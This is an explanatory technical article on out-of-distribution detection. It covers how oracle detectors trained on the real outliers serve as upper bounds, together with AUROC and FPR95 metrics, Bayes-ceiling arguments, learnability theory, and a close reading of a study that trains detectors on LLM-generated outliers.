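# Oracle baselines in out-of-distribution detection: training on the real outliers as an upper bound

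## Out-of-distribution detection and what a detector may learn from

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model's training covered, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person. Researchers have built dozens of detectors and rank them by how well they separate ordinary inputs from outliers drawn from another dataset. Some studies also include a detector trained on examples from the same outlier dataset used in the test. They call it an oracle or an ideal setting, and treat its score as an upper bound for every method trained without such examples. How much that bound means depends a good deal on what the other detectors learned from, and the options go beyond training with or without outliers.

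### A toxicity classifier and a maths problem

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 to classify online comments as toxic or harmless, using Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments with toxicity ratings. The classifier labels 92% of new comments correctly. They then gave it problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Neither of its two possible outputs is useful for a mathematics question, which should skip the toxicity filter in a working system.

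A classifier's output often looks confident even when the input is out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

Reader comments are in-distribution (ID) data for the toxicity classifier because they come from the distribution it was meant for. Inputs from any other distribution are OOD data, or outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers some 40 methods, gives a stricter definition, in which a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has practically none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals.

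Outliers are usually called near-OOD or far-OOD according to how much their content differs from the in-distribution data. For the toxicity classifier, mathematics problems and programming tasks are far-OOD because they belong to another domain. Sentences from film reviews and statements from ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset, are near-OOD, which usually makes them harder to detect. For images, the standard near-OOD pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny pictures with different object classes, while the house numbers in the SVHN dataset are far-OOD to both. ImageNet has a thousand very varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues instead sorted its outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far-OOD" there means easier to detect.

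### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector usually consists of a score and a threshold. The score measures how in-distribution an input looks, and the system accepts inputs above the threshold and flags the rest (some papers turn the sign round). Three scores turn up in most comparisons, and *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses all of them:

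- The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class.
- The energy score adds up the exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs, one per class, and takes the logarithm, so it keeps information about their overall size that the softmax divides away.
- The Mahalanobis distance works on the network's internal features: it measures how far an input lies from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely the training data spread in each direction.

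Two metrics then measure the detector's performance. The AUROC is the chance that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random outlier, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a test has 20 comments and 4 maths problems. One comment scores 0.3, nine score 0.7 and ten score 0.9. The problems score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. That makes 80 pairs of a comment and a problem. The comment scores higher in all 20 pairs with the first problem, all 20 with the second, 19 with the third and 10 with the fourth. That is 69 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 86%. Accepting 95% of the comments means accepting 19 of the 20, which puts the threshold at 0.7. One of the four problems, the one that scores 0.8, is also accepted, so the FPR95 is 25%.

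The maximum softmax probability does far worse on the real GSM8K problems. Abbas and colleagues report an FPR95 of 100% and an AUROC of 41%, which is worse than guessing, because the classifier tends to give higher top probabilities to school mathematics than to reader comments. The energy score has an FPR95 of 96% and an AUROC of 55%. A score can also do well on one metric and badly on the other. On MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, the softmax score has a fairly good AUROC of 78% but an FPR95 of 100%, because every task scores above the threshold, which excludes only the lowest-scoring 5% of comments.

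Some papers, particularly in anomaly detection, calculate FPR95 with the anomaly as the positive class instead of the ID input. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. In the small example, catching 95% of four problems means catching all four. The threshold has to rise above 0.8, and 10 of the 20 comments then fall below it too, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 50%. The AUROC stays at 86%, because swapping the classes doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies cite one another and switch between the two versions without explanation. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count the outlier as positive, and so do Zhang and colleagues, so the FPR95 figures from both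 papers can't be compared directly with those of Abbas and colleagues.

### From no outliers to the test set itself

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that adding a class for everything else, which would be a third class for the toxicity classifier, can work in general. It is unclear whether this class should cover every other possible input or only natural ones, and a finite sample is unlikely to capture the variety of either. How well the classifier detects outliers therefore depends heavily on which ones it is trained on.

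The three scores above need no outliers. Even the threshold can come from ID data alone, because it can be set to accept 95% of ID comments.

Other methods require setting one or two constants. ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score by Liang and colleagues, divides the raw outputs by a "temperature" and alters each input slightly before scoring it. Lee and Kang (2026) note in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that methods of this kind use OOD samples to choose the temperature and the size of the alteration. Zhang and colleagues set aside validation outliers that share no category with the test outliers, whereas choosing the constants on the target OOD dataset, the one used for the test, is oracle tuning.

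Synthetic outliers give the detector thousands of examples to learn from without any real outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method called VOS, which estimates the feature distribution of each ID class and draws artificial outliers from the low-likelihood regions. Abbas and colleagues had a large language model write the outliers as text. For far-OOD data, the model first wrote a few seed examples and then used them as examples to follow for the rest.

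Auxiliary outliers are real examples from a source other than the target OOD dataset. The best-known way to use them is Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which trains the classifier on a loss with two terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss, which rewards a high probability for the right class on ID inputs. The second applies to the auxiliary outliers. Because these have no right class, it penalises any departure from equal probabilities for all classes. A weight (0.5 in the image experiments) sets how much the second term counts. After training, the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

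For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, and removed any images that also appear in CIFAR. They tested on other outlier datasets. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after exposure to natural images. Variety did matter, since exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10's ten classes hardly helped, while 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as the full set.

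The gains are less consistent in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure raises near-OOD AUROC from the plain softmax score's 80.3% to 88.3%, but far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID data, far-OOD AUROC drops from 90.1% to 89.0%. The auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-100 are ImageNet pictures, and one of the two near-OOD test datasets, Tiny ImageNet, is also a subset of ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but their common source may explain part of the larger near-OOD gain. In the first version of the benchmark, the training and test outliers did share categories, which, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, in effect turned the task into supervised classification.

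Outlier Exposure remains a baseline for new work. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a variant of it with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. The variant lowers FPR95 from 69% to 64% but loses five points of AUROC, so which method is better depends on the metric.

### Learning from deployment data

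Clean auxiliary outliers take work to collect, and they may look nothing like what a deployed system receives. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) proposed learning from the system's own incoming data, an unlabelled mixture of ID inputs and outliers. Their method, WOODS, trains a detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible while flagging no more than about 5% of a separate set of labelled ID data and keeping the classifier reasonably accurate. The ID inputs in the mixture resemble the labelled ones, so the detector cannot flag many of them without exceeding the 5% limit, and it has to flag mainly outliers instead.

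In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) first filter the mixture. For each unlabelled input, they compute the gradient, meaning how training on that input would change the network's weights, and subtract the average gradient of the ID data. They find the direction along which these differences are largest, and inputs with large differences in that direction become candidate outliers. A second classifier then learns to separate the candidates from labelled ID data. The method can work well even with a rough filter. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and pictures of textures as outliers, the filter missed 30% of the outliers, but the method's FPR95 on that dataset was under 6%.

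Both groups simulate the mixture, and the choice of outliers in it turns out to matter enormously. In their main experiments, a test on SVHN comes after training on a mixture of 90% CIFAR images and 10% SVHN images. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also ran WOODS with random web images in place of the target OOD dataset. Their FPR95 figures, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and ID inputs as the positive class, are these:

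| Outliers in training | SVHN | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Web images, 10% of the mixture | 71.7% | 64.2% |
| Web images only, no ID data mixed in | 62.1% | 54.6% |
| Target OOD dataset, 10% of the mixture | 0.5% | 37.9% |

The last three rows all come from WOODS, so a change of algorithm does not explain the drop to 0.5%. Outlier Exposure's figure on SVHN also drops, from 79.6% when web images make up a tenth of the mixture to 1.6% when SVHN images replace them. More relevant outliers do not always give better results, however. On Places365, Outlier Exposure does slightly better with web images alone (55.7%) than with a mixture that is one-tenth Places365 (60.2%), probably because it also treats the ID images in the mixture as outliers.

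Du and colleagues reduce the average FPR95 over five datasets to 1.9%, again with the target OOD dataset in the mixture. Their theoretical guarantee likewise covers only outliers from the same distribution as those in the mixture. This setup is a fair model of deployment if the outliers a system meets in the future resemble those it has already met. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison on plant-disease images, calls the WOODS assumption the most realistic of any it studies, but the outliers in its own mixture all come from the training part of a single dataset, ImageNet-O. The lack of labels is realistic, but a deployed system may not receive a steady supply of one familiar kind of outlier.

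### Where the oracle stands

An oracle detector is trained on labelled examples of the target OOD dataset and tested on other examples of the same dataset. For the toxicity classifier, this means training on one part of GSM8K, with a third class for the outliers, and testing on another part. Abbas and colleagues call this the ideal setting but concede that it does not reflect real conditions, where an outlier can be anything. For this one kind of outlier, though, no other training data could be more relevant, and with enough examples a detector can approach the best possible separation between these outliers and the in-distribution data.

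Training on the test examples themselves would go one step further and make the score worthless. Large networks can fit even random labels, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues mention. Such a network could learn to flag an arbitrary 500 of 1,000 reader comments and reach an AUROC of 100% on those same 1,000, but it would score 50% on fresh comments. Keeping the training and test examples apart protects the oracle from this kind of memorisation. Lee and Kang argue that testing on fresh examples of the same dataset rules out memorising single images, but that a detector can still do well by recognising the dataset. For example, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising GSM8K's house style, without learning anything else about how other text differs from reader comments.

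## What an oracle detector is and what its score bounds

Even an oracle detector can't always reach an AUROC of 100%, because some texts could equally well have come from either source, and more training doesn't help with those. For example, a short word problem about sharing a restaurant bill could pass for a reader's comment. Any pair of ID and OOD distributions therefore has a highest achievable score, called the Bayes ceiling, and training an oracle is an attempt to reach it.

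### The best possible ranking

Suppose a system receives a mixture of ID inputs and outliers, and the outliers all come from one known distribution. Write p(x | ID) for the probability density of an input x among ID inputs, p(x | OOD) for its density among the outliers, and p(ID) and p(OOD) for their shares of the mixture. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is in-distribution:

p(ID | x) = p(x | ID) p(ID) / [p(x | ID) p(ID) + p(x | OOD) p(OOD)]

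Dividing the top and bottom by p(x | OOD) p(ID) gives a shorter form:

p(ID | x) = r / (r + λ), with r = p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) and λ = p(OOD) / p(ID)

Here r is the likelihood ratio, and λ is the same for every input. Since r / (r + λ) increases with r, p(ID | x) and the likelihood ratio rank all inputs in the same order. Suppose a text is 20 times as likely among reader comments as among maths problems. If comments and problems are equally common, the text has a 20/21, or 95%, chance of being a comment. If problems outnumber comments ten to one, its chance falls to 20/30, or 67%. The chances for other texts fall too, but the order of the texts doesn't change.

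AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score orders the inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, in which case they also have the same FPR95. Someone training an oracle therefore doesn't need to know how common outliers will be in deployment.

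The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other order does better. A detector that must accept 95% of ID inputs has to choose which regions of inputs to accept, and every region also lets in some outliers. The likelihood ratio measures how much ID data a region contributes per outlier let in. Accepting the regions with the highest ratio first therefore lets in the fewest outliers, which gives the lowest possible FPR95. The same argument holds for every other percentage, so this order also gives the highest possible AUROC.

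The Bayes ceiling is the AUROC of this order, and it is 100% only if the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. Apart from luck with a finite test set, every detector scores at or below it, including a trained oracle. If an oracle reaches 97%, the ceiling is at least 97%, so the oracle's score is a lower bound on the ceiling. It works as an upper bound for other methods only if the oracle is close to the ceiling, which has to be argued separately.

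The likelihood ratio also shows the implicit assumption behind a detector that uses ID data alone. If the outliers are uniform noise, p(x | OOD) is constant and the ratio ranks inputs by p(x | ID), so scoring inputs by their ID density is the ideal way to detect uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise. It reached 100% on noise but averaged 46% on seven other outlier datasets, so an oracle for noise is of little use for detecting other outliers.

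### Ways to train an oracle

Nobody can write down the density of reader comments or photographs, so an oracle has to learn the ratio from examples. The simplest way is a binary classifier that outputs a probability q that the input is in-distribution. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log q for an ID example and −log(1 − q) for an outlier. At an input where a fraction p of the training examples is ID, the expected loss is

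−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier outputs p(ID | x), the optimal score.

Another way is to add an outlier class to an ordinary K-class classifier. The ideal output is 1 − p(ID | x) for the outlier class and, for each ordinary class, p(ID | x) times the probability of that class given that the input is ID.

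The Outlier Exposure loss of Hendrycks and colleagues also produces an oracle if the outliers come from the target OOD dataset. This loss pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all K classes on outliers. With the outliers weighted by λ, the ideal predicted probability of each class is p(ID | x) times the class's probability given an ID input, plus (1 − p(ID | x)) times 1/K.

These outputs lead to three scores. Write m(x) for the highest class probability given that x is in-distribution.

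- s1 = p(ID | x). This is the output of the binary classifier, or one minus the probability of the extra class.
- s2 = p(ID | x) · m(x). This is the highest probability among the ordinary classes when there is an extra class.
- s3 = p(ID | x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K. This is the highest class probability after training with the Outlier Exposure loss.

When the training and test outliers come from the same distribution, s1 is optimal. The other two also depend on how sure the classifier is of the class, which can change the order for the worse. Here are some made-up values for the toxicity classifier, which has two classes:

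| Input | Chance of being ID | m(x) | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic comment | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Comment that could go either way | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Maths problem told as a chatty story | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary maths problem | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.505 |

Only s1 ranks both comments above both problems. s2 ranks the chatty problem above the borderline comment. s3 ranks even the ordinary problem, which has only a 1% chance of being a comment, above the borderline comment.

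Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which this causes detection to fail. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Half of the photographs show the side that is the same in every country, so the best prediction for them gives all countries equal probability. The training outliers are poker chips, and the Outlier Exposure loss trains the classifier to give them equal probabilities too. Half of the coins therefore tie with the chips, which makes the AUROC 75%. The Bayes ceiling is 100%, because coins and poker chips are easy to tell apart. More data wouldn't help, since the predictions that minimize the loss produce the tie. Both s1 and s2 from a classifier with an extra class separate the coins from the chips.

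A fourth approach, energy-based fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues, trains a classifier so that its energy score is high on ID inputs and low on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal energy score is a linear function of p(ID | x), so it ranks inputs exactly as s1 does.

### CIFAR-100 against OpenImages

The scores that are worse in theory exist for a reason, which shows up once the test outliers differ from the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with an extra class for outliers. The outliers were nearly nine million photographs from OpenImages, a large public collection, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. The test used 10,000 different OpenImages photographs, which makes these classifiers oracles for OpenImages, and several other outlier datasets that they had not trained on. The average AUROC over five training runs was:

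| Test outliers | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (source of the training outliers) | 99.92% | 99.55% |
| SVHN | 97.17% | 90.45% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.57% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.96% | 75.34% |

On OpenImages, s1 is slightly better than s2, as the theory predicts, and the difference is larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, s1 is more than 14 points worse than s2. The maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier that never saw an outlier reaches 76% there, so s1 is worse than no outlier training and s2 is only about as good. On SVHN, s1 is better than s2, so the class information in s2 isn't always an advantage on unfamiliar outliers. s3 is almost identical to s2 because with 100 classes the 1/K in the formula is only 0.01.

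CIFAR-10 is hard for a detector that is nearly perfect on OpenImages, probably in part because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A classifier can separate CIFAR-100 from OpenImages partly by the look of the source, but CIFAR-10 has the same look as CIFAR-100. When Bitterwolf and colleagues took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images instead, the oracle score of s1, measured on other images from that collection, fell by more than ten points to 89%, while its score on CIFAR-10 rose by 18 points to 79%. Other explanations are possible, since the training recipe differed slightly and some pictures in the larger collection may show objects from CIFAR-100's classes.

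A more extreme case came up during data preparation. When the ID images and the training outliers were shrunk with different resizing methods, the binary classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but learned nothing that carried over to other outliers. The Bayes ceiling reflects every difference between two datasets, including the resizing method and the camera, because an ideal detector uses them all. A ceiling close to 100% therefore doesn't show that the content of the outliers is easy to recognise, since an oracle may reach it through what Lee and Kang call dataset identity.

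### Two kinds of outlier in a plane

Nobody knows the Bayes ceiling for real images, but we can calculate it in a small artificial case. Let each input be a point (u, v) in the plane. ID data follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Outliers A and B follow the same distribution, but centred on (3, 0) and (0, 3) respectively.

The density of the ID data is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2) and that of A to exp(−((u − 3)² + v²)/2). The v terms cancel in the ratio of the ID density to A's, which is exp(4.5 − 3u), so the ideal oracle's outlier score for A depends only on u and increases with it. Its AUROC is the probability that a random outlier from A has a larger u than a random ID point. The outlier's u minus the ID point's u is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 2, so the Bayes ceiling for A is Φ(3/√2), or 98.3%, where Φ is the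 cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

The same oracle has an AUROC of 50% on B, which is no better than chance, because the outliers in B are shifted upwards and their u values have the same distribution as those of the ID data. On outliers centred at (−3, 0), the oracle for A has an AUROC of 1.7%, because it scores points far to the left as the most likely to be ID.

A detector that has seen no outliers can score each point by its distance from the origin, which for this ID distribution is the Mahalanobis distance with a single class. Its AUROC is 1 − exp(−9/4)/2, or 94.7%, on A, B and any other outliers of this shape centred at distance 3 from the origin.

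One could try to cover both kinds of outliers by training on A and B together. A linear detector can only rank points along one direction, and the best direction here is the diagonal. Along the diagonal, each group of outliers is only 3/√2, or about 2.1, away from the ID data, so the AUROC on each is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%.

| Score | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | FPR95 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal oracle for A | 98.3% | 50.0% | 9% |
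| Best possible score for A and B mixed equally | 97% | 97% | 14% |
| Distance from the origin (no outliers) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 23% |
| Linear oracle for A and B | 93.3% | 93.3% | 32% |

The linear oracle was trained on exactly the outliers in the test, but it lost to a detector that had seen none. Its limitation was the linear boundary, since a more flexible model trained on the same mixture could get close to 97%. A straight line can't separate a round cloud from the regions to its right and above it without cutting off some of the cloud. If a study reported the linear oracle's 93.3% as the upper bound for methods without outliers, the bound would be wrong, because one of the oldest of those methods exceeds it.

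### Why a trained oracle falls short of the ceiling

The linear oracle falls short because of its model class. Oracles that can adjust only a few numbers fall short on real images for the same reason. One version of the Mahalanobis method calculates a distance at several layers of the network and learns one weight per layer from ID examples and outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues fitted these weights on OpenImages, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, and the method reached an AUROC of 77.5% on other OpenImages photographs. Whole networks trained on OpenImages get over 99%. The Mahalanobis method used a different network, but that is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap.

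A detector may also lack the information it needs. In the plane, a detector that reads only v has a ceiling of 50% on A, however it is trained. An oracle built on a classifier's internal features can have the same problem, because the classifier may discard details that don't help it tell its own classes apart. The ceiling for the features then limits the oracle's score. This ceiling can be lower than the ceiling for the inputs but never higher.

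An oracle can also fall short of the ceiling because it has too few outlier examples, and the shortfall is larger in many dimensions. If every point in the plane, ID or outlier, gets 998 more coordinates of standard Gaussian noise, the ceiling on A is still 98.3%, since the noise carries no information. A simple oracle might average its outlier examples and score each input by its position along the line from the ID centre to that average. This is the right kind of model, and with 10,000 examples from A it practically reaches the ceiling. With 100 examples, random errors in the 1,000 coordinates tilt the line so much that the AUROC drops to about 93%. Distance from the origin, which uses no outliers, drops much further, to about 56%, because a shift of 3 in one coordinate hardly changes the length of a vector with 1,000 noisy ones. The two-dimensional example therefore makes the method without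 outliers look better than it would in realistic dimensions, where even a mediocre oracle can be far ahead of it.

An oracle's score also depends on the loss, as in the coin example, and on the weight the loss gives to outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues varied this weight from 0.1 to 2 for Outlier Exposure, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The FPR95 on OpenImages, the source of the training outliers, fell from 17.9% at the lowest weight to 0.9% at the highest. The detectors at both extremes are by definition oracles for OpenImages, so a paper could have reported either score as its upper bound.

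Finally, two training procedures with the same ideal solution can produce different detectors. Energy-based fine-tuning and s1 with an extra class should rank inputs identically, but their FPR95 on OpenImages was 1.4% and 0.07%, respectively. Energy-based fine-tuning started from a trained classifier and ran for ten epochs, while the classifier with the extra class learned both tasks from the start, over 100 epochs. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their equivalences hold only in the limit and that a model may approach the ideal solution arbitrarily slowly.

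Each of these causes lowers the oracle's score without changing the ceiling. If another method beats an oracle on the target OOD dataset by more than chance would explain, the oracle was below the ceiling. It is harder to tell how far below the ceiling an unbeaten oracle is. An AUROC of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, but an AUROC of 90% could mean that the datasets overlap or that the oracle is poor, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

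### What a detector can learn without outliers

Training an oracle on one known outlier distribution is ordinary supervised learning, so the usual theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a model of limited complexity approaches the best score its class allows. No such general guarantee exists for detectors that see only ID data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a guarantee is possible.

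Their definition of learnability applies to a class of detectors and a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. The task is learnable if a single training algorithm, given n labelled ID examples and no outliers, has an expected loss close to that of the best detector in the class for every pair in the set. The gap must stay within a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for all pairs. The loss counts both wrongly handled ID inputs and missed outliers.

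If the set contains every conceivable pair, the task is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all detectors in the class flag the same inputs. The main obstacle is overlap between ID inputs and outliers. Where they look alike, the best decision depends on how common the outliers are. The detector should accept the doubtful inputs if outliers are very rare and flag them if outliers are very common. ID data don't show how common outliers are, so no algorithm trained on them alone can be right in both cases.

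Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable even over all non-overlapping pairs if the class of detectors meets three conditions: it has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension, which neural networks normally have), it can flag any given input, and at least one of its detectors accepts infinitely many inputs. A finite set of ID examples leaves infinitely many inputs unseen, and an unseen input can be in-distribution in one pair and an outlier in another.

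The positive results all restrict the possibilities further:

- For fully connected neural networks, the task is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. (The loss must also treat confusing two ID classes as no worse than flagging an ID input.)
- If there are only finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, and for any tolerance, one detector must come within that tolerance of the lowest possible loss on the ID data and, at the same time, on every OOD distribution that could accompany them.
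- The task is also learnable if a perfect detector exists for each pair, the class has limited complexity, and the density of an equal mixture of ID data and outliers stays between two fixed positive bounds over a region of finite size. The bounds prevent the data from concentrating in places that a sample would miss.
- If every outlier is at least some fixed distance from all ID data, the inputs fill a closed and bounded region and the ID classes are themselves learnable, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds. With enough ID examples, every new ID input has a close neighbour among them and no outlier does.

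The first result technically covers digital images, since there are only finitely many of them. But there are about 10^7398 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the result is of little practical use. The last result is more useful because it covers far-OOD data that are clearly separated from the ID data, such as house numbers against animals, provided that the distance measure reflects the difference. Near-OOD data may overlap with the ID data, and Fang and colleagues leave a theory of when such data can be detected as an open question. Overall, they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

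Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results for the uniform guarantee become positive under a weaker, non-uniform one. They also give algorithms and calculate how many examples these need.

No amount of ID data solves the problem in the plane, however, because the ID data are the same whether the outliers are A or B. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case by replacing the loss with the AUROC, and derives a condition that any learnable task must meet. For any mixture of two OOD distributions that could accompany the same ID data, the best AUROC on the mixture must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each. For A and B in equal parts, that average is 98.3%, but the best AUROC on the mixture is only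 93.3% with linear detectors and 97% with no restriction on the detector. The condition fails in both cases, so no algorithm trained only on ID data is guaranteed to approach the ceiling on whichever kind of outlier appears.

The same arithmetic affects any study that trains a separate oracle for each OOD dataset and averages their scores. The average for A and B would be 98.3%, which no single detector can reach on both, even if it is trained on both. The highest reachable average drops further as the possible outliers become more varied. Suppose their centre is still at a distance of 3 from the origin but is equally likely to lie in any direction. The likelihood ratio then depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so no detector can beat the 94.7% average of the distance score, which needs no outliers. An oracle for A still gets 98.3% on A, but the extra 3.6 points come from training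 on outliers from that direction. Without that information, a detector can't gain points in one direction without losing at least as much, on average, in the others.

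## How oracle scores are used as a ceiling in published studies

Most studies that include an oracle use it to measure how much performance a method loses because it never saw the real outliers. For example, in their text experiments, Abbas and colleagues train the same kind of classifier twice, once on outliers written by a language model and once on the original outliers. They label the second version "Original (Ideal)" in their results.

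### One classifier, two sources of outliers

Llama 3 70B generates the synthetic outliers. The detector is Llama-2 13B, an older and smaller model, which Abbas and colleagues fine-tune with a third class for outliers. The synthetic version and the oracle share this design, so a difference between their scores should come mostly from the outliers they were trained on.

The main comparison uses eight pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Four have Civil Comments as ID data, with GSM8K, MBPP, film-review sentences from SST-2, and ToxiGen as outliers. The other four have BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harmful content, as ID data. GSM8K and MBPP again serve as far-OOD data. The two near-OOD sets come from BeaverTails itself. One covers sexually explicit material, and the other covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. A detector can't separate these two sets from the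 ID data by a change of domain alone, since they come from the same collection.

The standard sample size is 6,000. MBPP is the exception, because its training part has only 374 programming tasks.

Each target dataset has its own prompt. The one for GSM8K, for example, specifies mathematics problems in that dataset's answer format, with worked steps followed by four hash signs and the final number. The synthetic version is therefore trained without any GSM8K problems, but whoever wrote its prompt knew what they look like. Its score measures how well a language model can imitate a known dataset from a description, which is easier than preparing for outliers nobody has described.

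Four methods that use no outliers complete the comparison. Two are the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. The others, ReAct and DICE, modify the network before computing a score: ReAct clips unusually large internal activations, and DICE keeps only the most important weights in the last layer. These are the FPR95 figures for three of the Civil Comments pairs, with ID inputs as the positive class:

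| OOD dataset | Best method without outliers | Synthetic outliers | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4% (energy score) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 64.1% (ReAct) | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| ToxiGen | 83.3% (ReAct) | 12.7% | 4.8% |

On GSM8K, training on real outliers brings no improvement over training on synthetic ones, because a classifier trained on Llama 3's imitation problems already rejects every real GSM8K problem. On the near-OOD datasets, there is a visible gap between training on synthetic and real outliers, but it is small compared with the gap between either of them and methods that use no outliers.

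Abbas and colleagues also tried the approach on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. These scores can be misleading for answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so it is useful to detect such answers. In this test, the synthetic version scored 95.20% and the oracle 94.80%.

### The share of the gap closed

A raw difference from the oracle is hard to interpret. Being 10 points behind means little if the methods without outliers are 90 points behind, and a lot if they are 12 points behind. One way to put the three numbers on a common scale is to calculate what share of the gap a method closes:

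share of the gap closed = (floor − method) / (floor − oracle)

The floor is the FPR95 of the best method that uses no outliers. The scale runs from 0% for a method no better than the floor to 100% for one that matches the oracle. On ToxiGen, the synthetic version closes (83.3 − 12.7) / (83.3 − 4.8), or 90%, of the gap between the floor and the oracle. On SST-2, it closes (64.1 − 10.2) / (64.1 − 0.1), or 84%. The shares are much lower on the two near-OOD BeaverTails sets, at about 50% and 62%.

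The BeaverTails figures are the most informative of the eight. They come from the pairs in which the outliers differ least from the ID data, where the language model's imitations recover only half to three-fifths of what real examples provide. From the GSM8K and MBPP results alone, a reader could easily conclude that real outliers were no longer needed.

The share of the gap that a detector closes does not measure how good the detector is. The synthetic version has a lower FPR95 on SST-2 than on ToxiGen, but it closes less of the gap on SST-2 because the oracle is almost perfect there. On ToxiGen, the oracle accepts 45 of the 940 test statements and the synthetic version accepts 119. On SST-2, the oracle accepts one of the 1,821 test sentences and the synthetic version accepts 185, so an operator who has to deal with every accepted outlier might not be impressed that it closes 84% of the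 gap.

It also matters whether the oracle is close to the Bayes ceiling. A better oracle would increase the denominator and shrink the share, but FPR95 can't go below zero, which limits how far the share can fall. If a perfect detector could reject every ToxiGen statement, the synthetic version's share would be (83.3 − 12.7) / 83.3, or 85% instead of 90%. On SST-2 the share would barely change, because the oracle's FPR95 is already within a tenth of a point of zero. So for these two datasets we can say roughly how close synthetic outliers come to the best possible detector, even without knowing the ceiling.

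### What the floor contributes

The choice of floor also affects the result. If the maximum softmax probability were the only baseline on SST-2, the floor would be 92.3% and the share would rise from 84% to 89%. A study can therefore make its method look closer to the ceiling by leaving out the strongest baseline or implementing it badly.

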